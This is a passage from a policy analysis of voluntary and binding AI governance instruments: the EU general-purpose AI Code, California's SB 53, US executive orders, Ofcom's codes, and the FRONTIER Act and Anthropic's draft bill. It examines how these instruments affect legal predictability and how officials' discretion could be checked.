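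American instruments have less to support their authority. Trump has an electoral mandate, but Congress did not authorise the Joint Commitment, and six of the companies it addresses agreed its terms with the White House. The NSA's expertise is a good reason for it to test models for cyber capabilities. It doesn't justify keeping the testing framework unpublished, which prevents outsiders from judging the procedure. California's SB 53 has the clearest democratic origin because elected legislators passed it, but each company writes most of the promises that the state then enforces.

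Good results could still make up for some of these weaknesses, as Schmidt allows, but most of these texts have been in use too briefly for anyone to claim such results yet.

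## Do voluntary instruments make the law more predictable?

A code can be useful even if its drafters had a weak claim to write it, as long as it helps companies plan. The Commission promises signatories of the general-purpose AI Code more legal certainty, while some lawyers think the Code has created new uncertainty. Both can be right, because predictability depends on whether a company can find out what the authorities expect and what will happen if it does something else, and on whether those answers will still hold by the time it has acted on them. Voluntary instruments have mostly helped companies learn what officials expect. They have done much less to clarify the consequences of departing from those expectations, or how long the answers will last.

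### Finding out what officials expect

Article 53 of the AI Act requires providers to give information to companies that build on their models, but sets no deadline. Signatories of the Code commit to answering requests for this information within 14 days. According to the law firm Kennedys, they also commit to keeping old versions of their model documentation for ten years, reassessing their safety framework at least every 12 months, and keeping their web crawlers away from sites that courts or public authorities have found to infringe copyright on a commercial scale. In July 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models.

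Some smaller providers agree. The German developer Aleph Alpha says in *A Signature and a Stance* that it signed partly because the Code helps create legal certainty and can change with the technology. But the AI Office had invited Aleph Alpha to contribute to the drafting, so the developer knew the text earlier and better than most companies of its size.

A binding duty can be much vaguer than a voluntary commitment. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the Act has required companies that supply or use AI to ensure a "sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) describes a survey of companies that had pledged to apply parts of the Act early. Of those that answered a question about Article 4, 54 per cent had spent extra money because they were unsure what it required, even though they already trained their staff. These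 companies wanted to comply, and a short list of accepted measures would probably have saved them the money.

Detailed texts also raise new questions, however. The European Commission report on how to divide responsibility for risk concentrates on Measure 8.1 of the Code because "the need for clarification is greatest here". Another commitment requires independent external evaluations, but only if the signatory can find qualified evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that the small number of assessors may limit how often these evaluations happen. The AI Office has since published a workshop report on what makes an evaluator qualified and independent (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*). A signatory that wants to know whether it may skip an external evaluation therefore has to consult the Act, the Code and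 the workshop report.

### What companies told the Commission

The Commission consulted companies and others several times in 2025 about their difficulties with the AI Act.

| Consultation in 2025 | Replies | Main difficulties reported |
|---|---|---|
| Public consultation, April to June | 230 | AI developers: missing standards and guidance (62 replies); unclear scope and rules (52) |
| Panel of small and medium-sized firms, September to October | 106 | Unclear scope and rules (30%); access to standards and guidance (18%); not knowing which authority supervises them (13%) |
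| Survey of companies that pledged early compliance, September | 44 | Ambiguous requirements and lack of guidance (75%); late standards (52.5%) |
| Call for evidence, September to October | 512 | Businesses: missing standards and guidance, and national authorities not yet in place |

Companies wanted more guidance, which suggests they find it useful. But most of their answers concerned high-risk AI systems, for which the standards were late. No published survey seems to cover whether the Code's signatories think it made their duties clearer. The respondents also chose to take part, and many had a reason to stress uncertainty because they wanted the Commission to delay the rules. Companies and business associations sent 63 per cent of the replies to the call for evidence.

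The evidence on cost is even thinner. The European Commission accepts that there are no reliable figures for the cost of complying with the Act. It estimated that applying the high-risk rules without standards would cost companies an extra €68 million to €204 million a year, based on an average increase of 34 per cent reported in the survey of 44. The percentages it published for this question suggest that there were only 15 or 30 respondents, 40 per cent of whom gave no figure. The average seems to count those companies as expecting no increase. Without them it would be about 57 per cent.

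Independent studies are small too, so they can show which problems exist but not how common they are. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral, and concluded that harmonised standards are central to efficient compliance. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* draws on 15 interviews and a workshop. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026) surveyed 15 people, of whom 12 named legal and liability risks as a main concern about non-compliance and seven spent less than ten hours a month on compliance.

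For general-purpose models, The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) put the cost of compliance at 0.07 to 1.34 per cent of the total investment in a model, or €70,000 to €1.34 million for a model that cost €100 million. The group made this estimate before the Act was final and used it to argue for stricter rules. Industry groups describe heavier burdens. The German AI association KIBV (2026) quotes a mid-sized company that had put "enormous resources in personnel and external consultancy" into compliance without improving its product. ACT, a trade association for app developers, estimates that small technology firms in the EU and the UK lose €94,000 to €322,000 a year from delayed AI models and launches. Because that estimate measures losses from delay, it is little evidence of whether guidance is clear.

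### What follows from choosing another method

A provider that departs from the Code breaks no law by doing so, but it does not know what the AI Office will accept instead. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists what a non-signatory may need, including gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation. The Commission does not appear to have published an example of an alternative it found adequate. Such an example would help show other providers how far their methods may differ from the Code.

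Even specialists disagree about how much protection the Code gives. *Frontier AI Auditing* and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) both state that following it brings a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Codes do not grant that presumption, so a signatory that relied on either paper would overestimate its legal protection.

The procedure for fines was also unsettled when the Commission's powers took effect in August 2026. Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, reported in October that the rules were still in draft. Under the draft, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, but any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a maximum of ten years. Companies could see the Commission's file only through outside advisers. This uncertainty affects signatories as much as other companies.

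### Has the Code created a two-tier system?

In July 2025 Barry Scannell and Leo Moore, two lawyers at William Fry, argued that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI created legal uncertainty for providers that did not sign it. According to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*, they noted that until August 2026 the AI Office would support signatories that had not yet fully complied and treat them as acting in good faith, while non-signatories would face immediate legal risk. They also complained that the Commission had not yet published the template for training-data summaries or its guidelines for providers. The Commission published both before the end of July, but providers' duties under the AI Act began on 2 August.

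The claim about immediate risk was overstated, because the Commission could not fine any model provider before August 2026. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the AI Office's approach until then as very cooperative.

The lasting difference between signatories and other providers is how they prove compliance, and the European Commission promotes signing as the easier way. The best argument for favouring signatories is that the AI Office needs to ask fewer questions about methods it has already assessed. EU product law has long favoured companies that follow harmonised standards for the same reason. However, a smaller provider with a sound but unusual method still cannot find out in advance whether the method is adequate.

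### How long the answers last

The people who maintain a voluntary text can change it without a vote in any legislature. Under the Code's copyright chapter, for example, the EU is to publish a "dynamic" list of infringing sites to help signatories avoid them, according to Kennedys. Signatories have agreed to follow this list before seeing it, and a crawler that complied in March may have to skip more sites in June. A changing list is sensible because such sites often move, and a statute could not keep up.

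Legislation is not always more stable than voluntary instruments. The EU amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, and postponed the high-risk duties a few days before many of them were due to apply. Consumer groups and some standards bodies had warned the Commission that a delay would discourage companies from investing in compliance. A company that was ready for the original date had paid for its preparations up to 16 months earlier than necessary. EUbusiness reports that SMEunited, which represents small firms, welcomed the proposal to wait for standards and also insisted on stable rules that would let firms plan and invest, two aims that are hard to combine.

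In the United States, presidents have made much of federal AI policy by executive order, which a successor can revoke in a day. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to make developers of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations report their training plans, the security of their model weights and the results of their red-team tests to the government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

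A company that had set up a reporting process for the Commerce Department no longer had any use for it. The company's testing teams and records were still useful, because the EU Code and California's SB 53 later required similar work. SB 53 uses the same threshold as Biden's order, 10²⁶ operations. The Generative AI Profile that NIST wrote under the order also remained in place, and Texas's AI law refers to it.

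On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. It set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court, directed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks later. Large developers still needed the safety frameworks they had prepared for it, and any that had stopped preparing because of the order risked penalties. Preparing for Colorado's AI Act was less useful, because the state repealed the act's main duties before they took effect.

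In a June 2026 order, Trump revived federal attention to testing AI models before release, this time by inviting developers to give officials access to them. The law firm Linklaters warned its clients that "voluntary today does not mean voluntary forever". The order's ban on mandatory approval is legally effective, but a president can revise or repeal the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

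The binding reporting duty that Biden imposed lasted less than 15 months, while the voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the Commerce Department in 2024 continued under Trump. The agreements lasted because both administrations wanted to test the models and companies had reason to cooperate with both. But the agreements did not make the government's decisions predictable, as the June export controls on Anthropic showed.

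Companies can protect themselves by investing in work that several instruments require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that both the EU Code and SB 53 call for a safety framework, so if one of them disappeared, most of the work would still be useful. The overlap also creates difficulties because the requirements differ. Signatories of the Code send their frameworks to the AI Office, which judges them against detailed criteria, while California requires developers to publish theirs and to cover models they use only internally. A company can write one document that has to satisfy both authorities, or write two, as OpenAI did, which critics can then compare.

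### Who bears the uncertainty

Large developers had their own workshops with the Code's chairs and were already familiar with much of the safety chapter. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matches measures in a draft of that chapter with relevant passages from documents that more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had already published.

Small and open-source developers often face the more basic problem of finding out whether the rules apply to them. The Dutch chamber of commerce (KVK) questioned 651 entrepreneurs in June 2025, and its report *SMEs are aware of the possible impact, but do not act* describes them as largely unfamiliar with the AI Act. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, and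 found only 1,394 that mentioned the Act. Of the 1,012 that described models, 955 only claimed compliance or stated who was responsible for it, often in a sentence or two. The search counted only explicit mentions in English, and developers may document their compliance elsewhere, so the low number does not show that the rest are breaking the law.

One developer argued that a model was not general-purpose because its training had used less than 10²³ operations, a threshold the developer attributed to the Act. The threshold actually comes from the Commission's guidelines, which do not bind courts. The AI Office would probably reach the same conclusion about the model, so the guidelines gave the developer a useful answer. But that answer covers only the duties on general-purpose models. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues point out that the Act's rules on transparency and high-risk uses could still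 apply.

The guidelines also help open-source developers. Someone who adapts another company's model generally becomes a provider only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Most people who fine-tune models at home or in a small company use far less, so they can ignore the Code. This threshold has probably removed more uncertainty for small developers than all the Code's commitments.

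Open-source developers who do train large models face harder questions. A licence that allows only research can disqualify a model from the Act's open-source exemption, according to *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025), which warns that legal uncertainty may deter company researchers from publishing their models. Developers also cannot easily monitor an open-weight model once other people have copied it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that the Code therefore encourages safeguards before release, but that it was still uncertain how most open-weight developers would respond.

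Eight of the Code's 28 full signatories on an earlier European Commission list were no longer listed by September 2026, and none of the eight was a large developer. The Commission gave no reason, and some of the companies may have realised that they did not provide a general-purpose model. The newer code on labelling AI content has attracted many more small companies, which make up about half of its signatories, according to the Commission. A small company with a chatbot or image generator is likely to have a labelling duty, so it has more to gain from knowing how to comply.

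## What could keep officials' discretion in check?

Companies would find voluntary instruments more predictable if officials had less freedom in applying them. That freedom is greatest when the same office helps write a text, judges whether it is adequate, decides whom to question and proposes the penalty. Officials in that position can be biased without meaning to be, because people who have spent a year on one method tend to find others less convincing. Outsiders also never see the cases the office decides not to pursue.

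For general-purpose AI models in the EU, the AI Office comes close to holding all four roles. It chose the independent experts who wrote the Code, and it belongs to the Commission, which judged their text adequate. The Office also decides which developers to question and will presumably prepare the case for any fine, although only the Commission can impose one.

In the United States, more bodies share the work. The White House negotiated the Joint Commitment and oversaw the review framework. The NSA director decides which models the framework covers, the Commerce Department tests models and can restrict their export, and other agencies decide what to buy. But all these officials answer to the same president. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, a newsletter essay, notes that in June 2026 Anthropic was formally free to release Claude Fable 5 without approval, but that its unresolved disputes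 with the administration made doing so unwise.

Courts have allowed one body to hold several roles. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the US Supreme Court let a state medical board investigate a doctor and then decide whether to suspend his licence. In *Menarini* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a fine imposed by Italy's competition authority because a court could review it in full. Such review does little for companies that comply to avoid a dispute, so they need protection earlier.

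### Publishing guidance and inviting comments

In 2007 the White House budget office issued its *Bulletin for Agency Good Guidance Practices*, which tells agencies to list their significant guidance online and have a senior official approve it. If guidance will have an annual economic effect of $100 million or more, the agency should publish a draft, invite comments and respond to them. Staff should not depart from significant guidance without a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so the guidance limits officials as well as companies.

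Nobody can enforce the bulletin in court. It does not apply to independent regulators such as the Federal Reserve, so it would not have covered the 2026 guidance on banks' models. It also excludes most guidance on military functions, so the administration could argue that the bulletin does not cover the frontier review framework.

President Trump went further in October 2019 with Executive Order 13891, which required agencies to put all their guidance on a searchable website, withdraw whatever they left off it, and allow at least 30 days for comments on significant guidance. President Biden revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2021. Trump revoked Biden's revocation in January 2025 but did not expressly restore the 2019 order. A new president can therefore undo a check that depends on an executive order as easily as the policies it is meant to constrain.

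Congress has placed a firmer duty on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1997 the agency has had to seek comments before issuing guidance that sets out a new interpretation of the law, unless this is not feasible or appropriate. This causes delay, and some FDA guidance stays in draft for years. Companies often follow the draft in the meantime.

Officials who find consultation too slow may also stop writing guidance and make informal requests instead, which would leave companies worse off. A comment requirement therefore works best alongside limits on such requests. For frontier models, officials could keep the NSA's benchmark classified and still invite comments on the review procedure.

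### A right to an answer about other methods

The AI Act lets a provider that has not signed the Code comply by other adequate means, but it sets no procedure or deadline for the AI Office to accept or refuse a proposed method. The FDA has such a procedure for clinical trials. A drug company can send the agency its plan for a trial and ask whether the design could support approval. The agency aims to reply within 45 days. Once it agrees in writing, it can generally depart from the agreement only if the company consents or if a substantial scientific problem emerges after the trial begins.

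Under a similar rule, a provider with an unusual way of testing for cyber risks could submit it to the AI Office, which would have to accept it or give written reasons for refusing. The Office could publish its answers, without naming the provider, for others to use. The provider might also be able to challenge a formal refusal in court before it faces a fine.

The Office would need enough engineers to judge each proposal. Drug companies pay fees that help fund the FDA's reviews, but a small AI developer might not be able to afford such fees. An accepted method can turn out to be unsafe, and the provider would then cite the acceptance in its defence. That risk is greater for AI tests than for most drug trials, because a test that suits one model may miss the abilities of the next. An acceptance should therefore cover a named model and lapse when the provider changes it substantially.

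### How Ofcom's codes go through Parliament

The United Kingdom combines this freedom to choose another method with parliamentary control. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social media and search services to protect users from illegal content, and children from some legal but harmful content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that recommend ways to meet these duties. In November 2024, Ofcom confirmed that the Act covers some generative AI services, including chatbots that search several websites and services where users share AI-generated content with one another.

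Ofcom must consult on a draft code and send it to the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, who normally lays it before Parliament. Either House then has 40 days to reject it. If neither does, Ofcom issues the code, which takes effect 21 days later. Ofcom began consulting in November 2023 on its first codes, which covered illegal content. They reached Parliament on 16 December 2024 and took effect on 17 March 2025. The codes on protecting children followed in July 2025.

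A service that takes the measures a code recommends for a duty is treated as having complied with that duty. This limits Ofcom's discretion because the regulator cannot later decide that those measures were insufficient. The EU's Code does not offer a true safe harbour of this kind.

A service may also take other measures. It must then record in writing which recommended measures it left out, what it did instead and how this satisfies the Act, and it must have particular regard to users' freedom of expression and privacy. Departing from a code is not in itself a breach, but courts and Ofcom must take the code into account where it is relevant. The Act doesn't require Ofcom to approve alternatives in advance, so a service with an unusual method still faces some of the same uncertainty as a provider outside the EU Code.

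Parliament has limited control over the codes. It can reject a code but not amend it, and rejecting one would leave services without a safe harbour and the public without recommended protections. Neither House rejected the first codes. The Secretary of State can direct Ofcom to change a draft for exceptional reasons such as national security or public safety, which gives a minister some influence over an independent regulator. Ofcom still writes the codes, chooses whom to investigate and imposes fines of up to £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

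Online safety campaigners object to the safe harbour because a service that discovers a danger the code does not address can still claim to comply by taking the recommended measures. Ofcom responds by updating the codes, and it proposed more measures in June 2025. But each substantial update has to go through the same procedure, so the procedure that protects against arbitrary officials also makes it harder to respond to new risks.

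The EU moved away from formally approving codes in 2026, which made sense for a code with limited legal effect. If legislators turned the Code into a safe harbour, they would have good reason to bring back the vote by member states.

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, a proposal from the legal research institute LawAI, would involve the US Congress more directly. It would make certain government uses of AI illegal unless Congress passed a law approving the particular system, its users and its safeguards. Legislators could manage this for a few systems, but not for every new commercial model.

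### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

Officials rarely have a reason to reopen a measure that suits them, but an expiry date forces them to justify it again. Congress set one for section 215 of the Patriot Act, which the NSA used to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. When the power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress passed a law that ended the bulk collection. It let the remaining power lapse in March 2020.

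Section 215 also shows the limits of expiry dates, because Congress renewed the power several times before making any serious change. Renewal can become routine, particularly if nobody wants to be responsible for letting a security measure end. An expiry date on a code may also make companies hesitate to invest in methods that could lose their status in two years.

Expiry dates suit temporary restrictions better than they suit codes. If officials block a model, its developer needs to know when the order ends, and officials should have to produce fresh evidence to extend it. For codes and standards, a scheduled review that leaves the old text in place until a new one is ready avoids a gap between versions.

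### A court order before officials block a release

The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its export controls in June 2026. Under US workplace safety law, by contrast, an inspector who finds an imminent danger in a factory can urge the employer to remove it but cannot shut the factory. The Labor Department has to ask a federal court for an order. The court can issue one without notifying the employer, but that order lasts at most five days. If the department arbitrarily fails to go to court, workers at risk can sue to make it act, which is an unusual protection against officials who do too little.

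Ofcom also needs a court order to require payment companies or internet providers to cut off a service, although it can issue fines itself. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a general-purpose model without going to a judge.

Judges are a strong check on retaliation, because officials have to give their evidence to someone who does not work for them. But judges may know little about AI and have only days to learn. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that frontier models differ from factories because some mistakes with them cannot be undone. He would let the government stop a model first and argue about it afterwards, through a formal mechanism that a company could quickly challenge. This is reasonable when a model is helping someone build a weapon, but much less convincing when officials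 only want more time to test an unreleased model, since a judge could decide before the launch.

### Auditors and ombudsmen

An outside reviewer can examine cases that never reach a court. In the EU, the Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standards produced a public account of how the Commission checks them, which Corporate Europe Observatory could not have obtained by suing. But the process took 16 months from complaint to decision, and the Ombudsman could only make suggestions.

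EU competition law has a check with more influence over individual cases. A hearing officer who does not report to the investigating department settles disputes over companies' access to the case file and checks that they have had a proper chance to reply. The Commission could appoint one for AI cases without new legislation. This would add some delay, and critics could fairly object that the officer still worked for the Commission.

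An evaluator who tests a developer's safeguards gives officials independent evidence, which makes it harder for them to exaggerate or ignore a risk. But the evaluator does not usually examine why officials questioned one developer and not another. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) could examine those choices, but only if officials kept records of their requests.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require officials to prove

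Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill had six sponsors, three from each party, and went to two House committees on 23 July. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These minimums would reduce the incentive that California's SB 53 gives developers to promise less. The Under Secretary would have to consult the public on the requirements and review them at least once a year. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also have to hire a government-licensed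 verifier.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

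The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. This order lapses after at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, at which the Secretary must disclose the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. A final order requires a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days. Each renewal requires a new finding. The Secretary must send every order to Congress within three days, but only has to publish the final ones.

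This is a large improvement on an unexplained directive, but the Secretary would still issue the order, decide the outcome and could choose the hearing officer. Courts generally could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, and then could consider only whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. The bill preserves claims that the power itself is unconstitutional, but a developer that believed an order was retaliation for its speech might have to wait for a final order before challenging it.

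The June restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could have imposed a provisional order of that length and lifted it before any hearing, so no court would have examined whether the risk was real. But Anthropic would have received a statement of the reasons for the order and the conditions for lifting it, and Congress would have received a copy.

The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This clause covers any action with that "purpose or effect", so a developer could arguably use it against an informal request to delay a launch. The developer would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial reason for the request, so officials could avoid the clause by giving another reason or perhaps no reason.

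### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's outline

Anthropic circulated a different bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes an unfinished 37-page text with an empty findings section and several penalties left blank. The bill would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, and require outside evaluations every 180 days.

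Commerce would have to persuade a federal court in Washington to suspend a model, initially for 45 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, with the same thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

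Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the court's role in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but accepted that the standard should not be so high that officials can never use it. He also said the draft would not replace the government's export controls or other national security powers. If so, the court requirement would not have prevented the June directive, because Commerce used export controls. The FRONTIER Act would probably protect a developer more in that situation, since officials could not use another statute to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

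The two bills also differ on how evaluators would be overseen. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would certify themselves, and Commerce could not set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to be licensed, and the GAO would report every year on whether they are independent of the industry. But licensed verifiers would be immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the threat of losing a licence would have to keep them careful.

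On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a broader outline for a law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It proposes five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a limit on AI improving itself without human involvement, and control over the pace of the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei would let the government block both releases and internal training that present an "unacceptable risk to the public". He would require officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

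Under Amodei's outline, an unacceptable risk need not be imminent, so officials would have to prove less than under either bill. He does not appear to require a court order before they act. Officials would also gain a new kind of discretion, because somebody would have to decide how fast AI capabilities may advance, and the same limit could affect two companies very differently. The outline is a set of principles, not a draft law, and it leaves the standard of proof, time limits and appeals open. Those details would determine whether the process actually limited officials' discretion.

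Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expects that the new Democratic majority in Congress will try to regulate AI and that Trump will veto the result.

### Would a statute freeze bad rules or protect large companies?

Mandatory rules can outlast the technology they were written for. Hashim's main example is Anthropic's draft, which would override state laws on frontier AI while denying Commerce the power to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this with yearly reviews, but the Under Secretary could raise but not lower its thresholds for computing power and company size. If better algorithms let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power, those models would fall outside the Act until Congress amended it.

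LawAI had raised this problem in comments on a California expert report. It warned that a threshold can cover too few models as well as too many, and that legislators tend to leave out ways to update a law unless someone campaigns for them.

Without state laws, a mistake in the federal law would be more serious. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. A court could read "new" as sparing existing laws, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office defends preemption as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. A single rule is easier to follow, but it would prevent states from showing that a better one works.

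Others fear that regulation will protect the companies already in the market. *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (Lee, 2025) reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (Mowshowitz) quotes a statement from the Abundance Institute arguing that requiring approval before release would raise barriers to entry and concentrate power in regulators.

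The criticism is plausible for licences and expensive audits, but the FRONTIER Act applies its heaviest duties only to companies with billions in revenue. Emergency orders could reach any developer of a model above the computing threshold, and 45 days without sales would be much harder for a small developer to survive than a large one. A published law that provides for a hearing would probably still suit small developers better than the current unpublished framework.

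### Which remedy suits which route

Voluntary texts gain force in different ways, and no single remedy suits them all. Public comment does not restrain an official who applies pressure by phone, for example, and a court order would be an excessive response to a bank examiner's question.

| How the text gains force | Example | Most useful remedy | What would remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statute attaches a benefit to following it | EU Code; harmonised standards | A written answer, by a deadline, to companies that propose another method; a parliamentary vote if the text becomes a safe harbour | Small companies may still copy the text to save money |
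| A statute or contract copies it in | NIST profile in Texas law; federal "unbiased AI" clauses | Legislative review of each new version; public comment on standard clauses | Slower updates |
| An authority announces how it will use its powers | Bank model guidance; Commission guidelines | Publication, comment and scheduled review | Officials may turn to informal requests |
| A court uses it as a measure of care | Joint Commitment in a negligence case | Freedom to show that another method was equally careful | Different courts may reach different answers |
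| A company's promise becomes enforceable | Safety frameworks under SB 53 | Independent audits, with minimum requirements set after public comment | Companies may promise only the minimum |
| Officials press for compliance with other powers in reserve | Restrictions on AI models in June 2026 | Written reasons, an expiry date, and a court order or prompt independent hearing | Requests that neither side discloses |
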